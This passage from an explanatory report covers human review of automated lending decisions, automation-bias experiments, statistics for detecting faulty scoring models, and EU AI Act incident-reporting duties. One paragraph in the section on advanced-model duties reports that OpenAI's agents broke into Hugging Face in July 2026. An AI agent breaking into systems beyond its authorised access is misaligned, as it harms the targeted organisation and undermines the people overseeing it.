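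Appeals are much rarer once the patient has had the treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that people appealed about 263,000 of the 85 million claims denied by insurers on the federal marketplace, or 0.3%. The insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. Some of the unappealed denials were probably not worth contesting, since a quarter of the recorded reasons for denial were administrative, such as duplicate claims. But many people don't know their appeal rights. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

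At these two appeal rates, the lender would receive between 60 and 2,300 requests a year. Its system could therefore make hundreds of errors that no reviewer sees, however good the reviewers are.

### Poland and Catalonia

Poland introduced a system in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the system put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Staff could change a profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

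Disagreeing with the Polish profiling system took more effort than agreeing with it, which explains why staff accepted its results better than trust does. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the software recorded every change and employees were expected to type a justification. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

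In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as a prisoner committing another violent crime. They can change the risk level, and researchers found that they did so in about 3% of cases. The rate could be this low because the tool is accurate, because staff are inattentive, or both. But if the tool was wrong in, say, 10% of cases, staff corrected at most about a third of its errors.

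### When staff resisted wrong scores

In August 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a risk score from 1 to 20 to help staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. This gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond to wrong scores in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff had done.

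Staff noticed many of the scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The results supported their judgement, as more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The system marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked by mistake, a real but modest difference.

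The comparison is also limited because the corrected score is only a better estimate of the risk, and a family with a low score can still need help. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so few cases tested how staff would respond to an obvious error.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did as well as they did because they had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A loan officer who sees only the score and a summary has none of these advantages. Even with the full file, new employees may not have learned to decide without a score, so the result might not last as experienced staff leave.

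### Green's critique

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that most of the research suggests it does not. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

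Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight does harm by making a bad system look safe and by shifting blame from the officials who bought the system to the employee who approved its output. Green argues that an agency should repair or stop using a system that needs frequent overrides to be acceptable. Green also wants agencies to show that their planned oversight works and to get public approval before they adopt an algorithm.

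The demand for evidence is reasonable, since an agency can test its reviewers as easily as its model. The pessimism about reviewers is more justified for some tasks than for others. Much of the research concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nobody can look up the answer. A reviewer can catch an error much more easily when the system has counted a debt as unpaid and the reviewer has the receipt.

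Green objects that review on request puts the burden on people who may not know how to use it, and the insurance figures support this. Green also doubts that it produces better decisions, but the arithmetic is more encouraging on this point, since even the mediocre reviewers in the first example help when three in ten of the decisions they see are wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias lowers *c* by leading people to accept wrong advice and overlook problems that the machine did not flag. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, which raises *f*.

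*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest measured effects of wrong suggestions on reviewers' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

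Advice from language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since the advice contained deliberate errors in only half of their cases, the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large.

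*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring experiment in which 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview in each of several scenarios. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some people followed recommendations that they rated as poor or unimportant. Previous hiring experience made no apparent difference.

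Those participants had no job or company at stake. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to the lender's situation. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans, and were paid according to how well a chosen applicant performed. Some got advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Others got advice from a model that ignored both characteristics.

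The professionals followed the fairer model and the less fair one equally often. The fairer model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, partly because they overrode it to suit their own preferences. In interviews, they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. A lender that discovers bias in its model should therefore correct the model, because telling loan officers about it may change little.

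### Evidence from real work is less bleak

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter used experts doing something like their normal work. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and may know nothing about the task. The studies that found bias among experts doing realistic tasks found much less of it.

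Data from an actual recruitment platform support the same conclusion. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who searched a CV database themselves produced lists fairer to men and women than automatic matching did, and more deliberation made the lists fairer. But a recruiter who searches forms her own opinion, which is different from approving a ranking already on the screen.

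*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments. Doctors did not seem to copy the chatbot's output, since a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received its material from those of doctors who had not. The trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a serious error, because it did not include any planted ones.

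The experiments may overstate how often reviewers miss errors, because mistakes in them have no consequences. They may also understate it, because rare errors are easy to miss and the experiments contain so many. In the Pakistani trial, half the cases with altered advice were wrong, whereas a loan officer might check 50 sound decisions before reaching a bad one. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images, a task similar to checking baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

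### What helps reviewers

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research suggesting that people over-rely on a machine's answer less when they are asked to decide before seeing it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that this and similar methods reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, though people liked the most effective designs least. This gives the lender another reason to have reviewers note a provisional view before they see the score.

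Reviewers who form their own opinion before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38. Perhaps reviewers who change their answer after seeing AI advice should have to name the evidence that changed their minds.

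In the same experiment, experts abandoned correct answers in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure made the resulting errors larger. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance. Extra time per case probably helps most when the reviewer can use it to check something, such as a bank statement.

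*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it if checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. A loan officer can verify "three overdrafts since March, see page 4" in seconds, while "unstable finances" mainly gives her a reason to agree. Correcting an answer should also be easy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

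Information about how reliable a system's advice is can help reviewers judge when to doubt it. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each piece of advice, calculated from the verdicts of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial cannot show which signal mattered. If the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake, a green rating might make a reviewer more confident in the wrong advice.

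Lenders have trouble giving reviewers feedback from real cases. They find out when an approved borrower defaults, but they never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. They can fill part of this gap by mixing test files with known errors in with the real ones and telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed. Airports do this with artificial images of weapons in baggage scans. In Wolfe's later experiments, short sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people miss fewer rare targets. Nobody has shown that it works as well for loan files, where an error may be one wrong figure deep in a long file. The lender would also have to make sure that no test file ever produced a real letter or loan.

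De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias if they had to answer to others for their decisions. It also matters which decisions they have to justify. In Poland, staff had to justify only their disagreements with the system, which made agreement the safe choice. The lender should require a short reason whether reviewers agree or disagree with the system. It should judge reviewers by the accuracy of a sample of their decisions and not set a target for reversals, because a target would only encourage them to reverse enough decisions to meet it.

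### Why the override rate is not enough

In the notation of the first example, the override rate is ec + (1 − e)f, the share of cases in which reviewers correct an error plus the share in which they override a right answer. Very different reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose again that the system is wrong in 5% of cases.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors corrected | 40% | 78% |
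| Share of right answers spoiled | 4% | 2% |
| Override rate | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Error rate after review | 6.8% | 3.0% |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell that Reviewer A was making the decisions worse.

Reversal rates on appeal are just as ambiguous, and they vary widely between insurers. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of the appealed refusals in its Medicare Advantage plans, while Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may have refused too many sound requests, or its members may have appealed only when they had a strong case. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that doctors may also have left documents out of the original request, in which case the first refusal followed the rules and was reversed only because the missing documents were supplied.

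Appeal rules can also affect the reversal rate. Among the largest insurers in 2025, the rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% on the federal marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an independent body if the insurer upholds its refusal. A federal watchdog has suggested that this makes insurers check more carefully, so a higher reversal rate may partly reflect better review.

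To judge its reviewers, the lender has to estimate *c* and *f* separately, which it can do with test files whose correct result it already knows. It needs a fair number of them, because small samples give imprecise estimates. If reviewers correct 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate for *c* is 40%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. The lender also needs test files that the system decided correctly, to measure how many sound decisions the reviewers spoil. The planted errors should resemble the system's real errors, which the lender can learn about only by investigating past failures.

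## Detecting and reporting incidents

A lender can investigate only the failures it knows about. People notice within minutes when software crashes, but a fault that causes bad decisions while the software keeps running can last for months, because a wrong refusal looks the same as a correct one.

### Where failures first show

Complaints and requests for review often include evidence, such as a receipt for a paid debt, which makes them easy to act on. But most refused applicants never contact the lender, so it also needs ways to detect incidents that do not depend on applicants reporting them.

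The simplest way to detect incidents is to check incoming data. If applicants' median monthly income falls from $4,000 on Monday to $400 on Tuesday, the income field is almost certainly broken.

Drift is a slower problem. The applicants or the economy come to differ from those in the model's training data, and the model becomes less accurate. Lenders often look for it with the population stability index, which compares today's spread of scores with the spread at launch:

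PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here *e* is the share of applicants the lender expected in a band of scores, and *a* is the actual share.

| Score | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 620 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 620–699 | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| 700 and over | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Total | | | 0.055 |

By convention, an index under 0.1 means that the scores are stable, and one above 0.25 calls for an investigation. At 0.055 the lender would do nothing, although it now refuses 10,000 more people a year. (Lenders commonly use about ten bands, which could raise the figure somewhat.)

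Counting refusals works better here. With 400 applications per working day, the lender expects 80 refusals. The standard deviation, a measure of normal chance variation, is √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8. A day with 120 refusals is five standard deviations above expectation, so the lender would know by evening that something had changed. The cause might be a fault, or an advertising campaign that attracted riskier applicants.

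The lender should also chart refusals separately for each group in its impact assessment, such as people with short credit histories. Comparing ethnic groups is harder because European lenders rarely hold data on ethnicity. Article 4a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in 2026, allows but does not require deployers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. The lender must delete the data afterwards and may not pass them on, so it could send its vendor the refusal rate for each group but not the sensitive records behind the rates.

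Some faults are visible only to the vendor. If a bad update causes five wrong refusals at each of 40 lenders, no lender is likely to notice, but a vendor that collects its customers' reports would see 200 similar cases. A lender that receives a notice from the vendor should therefore search its own records, even if its charts look normal.

### Why wrong refusals stay hidden

An applicant who is refused a loan cannot show the lender that she would have repaid it. The lender's default figures may even improve, since a lender that refuses too many people often has few defaults among those it accepts.

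The error can also persist in later versions of the model. If the model wrongly treats nurses on temporary contracts as bad risks, the lender collects almost no new repayment records from them. The vendor then trains the next version on data in which they barely appear.

Credit bureau files can show how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders. But those loans may have carried higher interest rates, which make default more likely, and people whom every lender refused have no such record.

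A more direct test is to approve a few people the model would refuse. Suppose the lender approves 200 randomly chosen applicants with scores between 600 and 619. The model predicts that 160 will repay, and 180 do. This result is about 3.5 standard deviations above the prediction, so the model is very probably too pessimistic just below the cut-off. If each of the 20 defaults costs $3,000, the lender loses $60,000 before counting interest from the other loans. The test takes a year or more, and the lender learns nothing from it about people who scored 500.

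### Forty reversals instead of twenty

Reversals on review are the quickest direct evidence of wrong refusals, because a person has looked at the file. If reviewers normally reverse 4% of the refusals they reconsider, the lender expects 20 reversals in 500 reviews, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 4.38. Suppose it gets 40, which is about 4.6 standard deviations above expectation (20 / 4.38). If the reversal rate were still 4%, a total that high would occur about once in 30,000 batches of 500.

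The model may still be working properly. A new reviewer may be more lenient, or a consumer group may have started helping people with strong cases. To find out, the lender sorts the reversals by reviewer, reason, model version and type of applicant. Suppose 26 of the 40 reversals come from one postcode area, which accounted for 50 of the 500 reviews. At the normal rate, reviewers would have reversed two of those 50 refusals. Elsewhere, they reversed 14 of 450, or 3.1%, slightly below normal. A lenient reviewer would probably have raised the rate in every area.

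At 1,000 requests a year, collecting 500 reviews takes six months. The lender could have caught this much earlier with a monthly breakdown by area. In a typical month, the affected area had about eight reviews and four reversals, which would happen by chance about once in 6,000 months. Even if the lender checked 100 such breakdowns every month, chance would produce a result that extreme only about once in five years.

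### Triage, containment and evidence

Triage means deciding how urgent a signal is, usually before anyone knows the cause. Urgency depends on how many people the fault could affect, how badly it could affect them, whether it is still happening, and whether the harm will become harder to undo.

| Signal | Who decides | First step |
|---|---|---|
| One reversal because of a wrong bureau record | Reviewer | Correct the case and look for similar ones |
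| Refusals far above normal for a day | Overseer on duty | Stop automatic refusals and hold unsent notices |
| A protected group refused more often without a clear reason | Head of risk, with a lawyer | Suspend the system's use; tell the vendor and regulator |

Suppose the garbled income field raises the lender's refusal rate from 20% to 45%. The lender would then refuse 180 people a day instead of 80, so each day spent looking for the cause would add about 100 wrong refusals. The lender should contain the fault before diagnosing it. Having loan officers read all 180 files would take about 90 hours a day. Holding the refusals for a day or two would take much less staff time, and few applicants would suffer much from the delay.

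The overseer on duty can stop automatic refusals without anyone else's approval, but restarting them should take two people, including one who neither built nor bought the system. Stopping should be easier because a false alarm delays the lender's decisions by a day, while a missed incident harms people who may never find out.

Before anyone repairs the software, the lender should copy the model version, settings, logs and affected inputs, and suspend scheduled deletion. It should also note who learned what and when, since legal deadlines often start when a company becomes aware of a problem.

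The vendor must also tell the authorities before making any change that could obscure the cause of a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples such as software updates, new settings, overwritten training data and edited log files. The vendor does not have to wait for permission, so it could install a fix the same day it notifies the authorities, provided it has kept a copy of the faulty version.

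### What the EU requires after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Much of the data must come from deployers, so the provider's contracts should specify what they will send and how often. For credit scoring, the data should include refusals that were later reversed as well as defaults, because defaults reveal only the borrowers whom the model wrongly approved.

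Under Article 26(5), the lender must suspend use of the system and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor and then the authority. The European Commission interprets "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the vendor does not answer within another 24 hours, the lender takes over the vendor's reporting duties.

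The duty to suspend use of the system starts with a reasonable suspicion, before anyone has shown that the system harmed people. Banks satisfy the monitoring part of Article 26(5) by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, but that exception does not mention the duties to inform and suspend.

### When a wrong refusal is a serious incident

An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties intended to protect fundamental rights. If a wrong refusal of credit counts as serious, it will usually be because it breaches those duties.

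Under the draft guidance, a fault causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The effect can be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, a scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and a lender then refuses her a loan. The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by the system's users.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) takes such examples as a sign that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty. But the draft later narrows that duty considerably by making a breach of fundamental rights reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights "on a large scale". One wrongly refused loan can therefore meet the causation test without being reportable. A score that excludes people whose names come from a certain region would be reportable,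 because it affects a whole category of applicants.

The draft gives no figure for a large scale, so a vendor cannot be sure whether 50 wrong refusals would count.

The draft also describes sudden faults better than flaws present from the start. It defines an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to achieve the performance stated in the technical documentation. A vendor might argue that a model that has always marked down one district has not deviated from anything. The argument should fail, because the Commission's examples also include a design flaw, in which a model uses postcodes and systematically refuses applicants from minority neighbourhoods. The Commission could settle the point by adding design flaws to its definition.

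### When the lender's clock starts

Suppose the lender operates in the EU and the 40 reversals occur in the first half of 2028. The lender uses version 5.0 of the model, which the vendor first sold after the high-risk rules took effect. Most residents of the affected postcode area belong to an ethnic minority.

| Date | What the lender learns | What it or the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Reviewers reversed 40 refusals instead of 20 | The lender investigates |
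| 7 June | 26 reversals come from the one area | The lender suspends use and informs the vendor and authority |
| 14 June | Without the postcode, the area's refusal rate falls from 38% to 22% in a test on old applications | The lender tells the vendor that it has identified a serious incident |
| 16 June | | The vendor reports by this date if the two-day limit applies |
| 29 June | | Otherwise, the vendor reports by this date |

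If 5,000 people from the area applied during those six months, about 800 of them were denied a loan because of their postcode, which is surely a large scale.

Under Article 73, the vendor must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the serious incident, or 10 days if someone died. The draft guidance repeats these limits but gives no test for awareness. On 5 June the lender knew only that reversals had risen, and on 7 June it had a suspicious pattern. The best date to start counting from is probably 14 June, when the lender had evidence that the postcode was causing the refusals.

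Starting the clock only once the vendor's lawyers agree that it broke the law would defeat the purpose of an early warning. EU equality law permits a rule that disadvantages an ethnic group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The vendor would argue that postcodes predict default, and a court might take years to decide. The Act lets the vendor send an incomplete first report, which could describe the refusals and leave the legal question open.

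It is also unclear whose awareness starts the 15-day period, which runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the lender's awareness can start the vendor's 15 days, a lender that waits two weeks to tell the vendor leaves it one day to report. A vendor should therefore require its customers to notify it within 24 hours.

The two-day limit applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure and to "widespread" infringements. An infringement can be widespread if it harms people's collective interests in at least two other member states, or if the same operator commits it in at least three member states at once. An infringement involving a credit-scoring model that banks use across Europe might qualify. But the draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is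 doubtful whether fair access to credit counts.

After the vendor reports, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality agency. Latham & Watkins notes that the authority can order a recall or prohibit sales, and gives the maximum fine for failing to report as €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Act lists Article 26 but not Article 73 among the articles that carry this fine, so the lender seems more clearly exposed to it than the vendor. A regulator might have to rely on the Act's requirement for internal reporting procedures, or on penalties in national law, to penalise the vendor.

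Colorado would not require anyone to report the same fault. The state's 2024 act would have required deployers to tell the attorney general about algorithmic discrimination within 90 days of discovering it, but the legislature repealed the act.

### Who receives the report

Vendors normally report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The 2026 amendments created an exception for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the new Article 75(1a), vendors of these systems report to the Office instead. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Office's new powers.

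If the lender's vendor built its tool on another company's language model, the vendor would report to a national authority. If the maker of the language model sold the lending tool itself, it would report to the AI Office. The lender would still answer to its national authority, so each regulator could receive only part of the information. The Office must promptly pass the information it receives to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. For a US company that is often Ireland, even if the refused applicants live in Spain. National authorities remain responsible for systems that banks provide under financial supervision.

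Banks also report major computer failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU law on technology risks in finance. To avoid duplication, the AI Act requires providers with equivalent duties under other EU laws to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A bank that built its own scoring model would therefore report a two-day breakdown under the finance law and a discriminatory model under the AI Act.

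The guidance on incident reporting is still a draft. The version of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft almost eight weeks late and took comments until 7 November. According to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to complete the guidance in 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the document as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that postdates the July amendments and gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the reporting duty for Annex III systems. Vendors can use the draft to plan, but it still has blanks where the Commission meant to add examples, and the 24-hour limits could change.

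### How other reporting schemes compare

| Scheme | What triggers a report | Who reports | Time limit | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Provider | 15, 10 or 2 days | Not required |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours where feasible | Affected people, if the risk is high |
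| US crash reporting order | Crash involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Manufacturers and operators | 5 days for the gravest crashes | Mostly public |
| US medical-device rules | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Manufacturers; hospitals for some events | Usually 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days if urgent | Mostly public |
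| OECD common framework | AI incident or hazard | Nobody; voluntary | None | Depends on the user |

The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, which European data protection authorities interpret as having a reasonable degree of certainty that it occurred. The Commission could adopt the same test for AI incidents, which would support 14 June as the date of awareness in the lender's case. But the GDPR rule covers only breaches of security that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, so a discriminatory score would not qualify. The garbled income field comes closer because the update altered applicants' data, although the lender could dispute that a programming mistake is a breach of security. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches.

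The AI Act's time limits of 15, ten and two days also appear in the EU's medical-device law. The US device rules are broader in one respect, because they can require a report of a malfunction before it hurts anyone, whereas Article 73 of the AI Act requires actual harm. If the lender discovered the garbled income field before sending any refusals, the vendor would not have to report the fault, and other lenders with the same software might not hear of it in time.

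The US crash order is easier to apply because a collision has an obvious time and place. Manufacturers must report certain crashes if the driving system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, whether or not it caused the crash. Regulators could use a similar trigger for lending, such as a doubling of the reversal rate. That would avoid arguments over whether a breach has occurred, but it would also produce some reports about harmless changes.

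The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mainly rich countries, published its reporting framework in 2025. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts it. It also covers hazards, which are events that could have caused harm. The Commission wants the EU scheme to match the OECD's where possible, but their definitions differ on rights violations, which the OECD counts only if they are serious. The AI Act omits the word "serious", though the Commission's draft in effect restores it.

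### Duties on makers of the most advanced models

Separate rules apply to companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California passed its own law, SB 53, that September.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include injuries caused by loss of control over a model and harm from a catastrophic risk. Wrongly refusing credit to 10,000 people would not qualify, even if the credit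 system ran on one of these models.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the time limits in the Commission's template. These match the limits in Article 73 and add a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

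The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an early test of incident reporting. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office and the public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It would not have needed to ask for the number of incidents if the first reports had given it complete information.

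### How much goes unreported

The high-risk scheme has produced no data yet, but older schemes suggest that it will miss incidents. The US General Accounting Office estimated in 1986 that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of their problems with medical devices to the federal regulator. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side effects from medicines and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Many of those reports were voluntary, so a legal duty backed by fines might work better. However, staff at a bank cannot see that a refusal was wrong in the way a doctor can see a patient's rash.

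Incident records for AI medical devices are also sparse. In a 2025 study, Babic and colleagues linked 823 US-authorised AI devices to 943 reports of adverse events between 2010 and 2023. A few devices accounted for almost all the reports. The others may have been very safe, but some problems may also have gone unreported because, for example, a hospital blamed a missed tumour on the doctor and never suspected the software.

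Companies can also leave out the worst part of an incident. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise reported the crash but omitted the dragging, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine. Video of the crash exposed the omission. For a scoring model, the equivalent evidence is the decision records, which the vendor and lender hold.

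The AI Act provides one useful cross-check, because the lender must inform the authority as well as the vendor. If three banks notify an authority about the same model and its vendor reports nothing, the authority knows to question the vendor. This works only if deployers look for incidents, but a bank that finds discrimination in its own lending also creates evidence for a lawsuit against it. Regulators could reduce penalties for companies that report promptly, so that those that look for faults do not fare worse than those that avoid looking.

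The Commission defends its large-scale threshold as a way to filter out reports that need no action. That is reasonable for urgent notices, but the threshold also excludes scattered cases that could reveal a pattern. A short quarterly count of reversed decisions, grouped by cause, would give authorities information about these cases without requiring thousands of individual reports.

### What incident databases can support

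Several public databases collect reports of AI failures. Volunteers and editors add cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly from news articles, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds articles automatically. A lender can use these databases when it writes an impact assessment, because a failure at another company is good evidence that the same thing could happen again. An engineer can also turn a recorded case into a test.

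Incident databases are not very useful for measuring how often AI fails. Stanford University's AI Index, drawing on the AI Incident Database, counted 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024. The increase could reflect worse systems, wider use or more journalists writing about AI. Nobody knows how many decisions AI systems made in those years, so the counts can't give a failure rate.

Official databases have the same problem. In its first release of crash data on driver-assistance systems, in 2022, the US road safety regulator listed 392 crashes, of which 273 involved Teslas. Tesla had many of these cars on the road and could detect crashes remotely, while some competitors depended on customers or the police to report them. The regulator warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers.

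News reports are particularly poor evidence about lending. In 2019 a software entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's credit card gave him 20 times his wife's credit limit, and the case entered the AI Incident Database. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, although it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. The entrepreneur could compare his limit with his wife's, and he had a large audience. The 800 people refused because of their postcode would each have seen only an ordinary refusal letter, and their cases would probably reach a database only if the lender, its regulator or a journalist compared the records.

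## Tracing and correcting past wrong decisions

Repairing a faulty system protects only future applicants. The people it has already refused rarely know that anything went wrong, so the company has to find them. The company must establish the cause and dates of the fault, list the decisions it could have affected, recalculate them and tell the people concerned. Then it has to reverse the wrong decisions or pay compensation, and correct any wrong data it has passed on.

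### An error that lasted eleven weeks

In September 2027, a man with two jobs asks the invented lender to review a refusal from April. He earns $2,100 a month from one job and $1,300 from the other, has no unpaid debts and uses 48% of his credit limit. Under the simplified formula for version 4.2 of the vendor's model, he should have scored 640 + 34 − 0 − 48 = 626, six points above the cut-off, but his decision record shows 613. The input snapshot contains both wages, but the processed income is 2.1 instead of 3.4, so the lender's software dropped the second job before it passed his data to the model.

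On 1 October the lender compares the same two fields in its other records. It finds that the error began with a software update on 1 March and ended on 17 May, when another update happened to fix it. It should take these dates from the records rather than the release notes, because companies often install an update on some servers days before others.

The error had not shown up on the lender's charts because it caused only two to three wrong refusals a day (130 over 55 working days), and the daily number of refusals normally varies by about eight by chance.

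### Listing the people affected

The lender made about 22,000 decisions in those 11 weeks. It searches them for records where the wages in the input snapshot add up to more than the processed income, which gives it a list of 1,100 people. Searching by model version would not narrow down the decisions, because the model worked correctly and the lender used version 4.2 before, during and after the error.

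| Field in the decision record | What the lender uses it for | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
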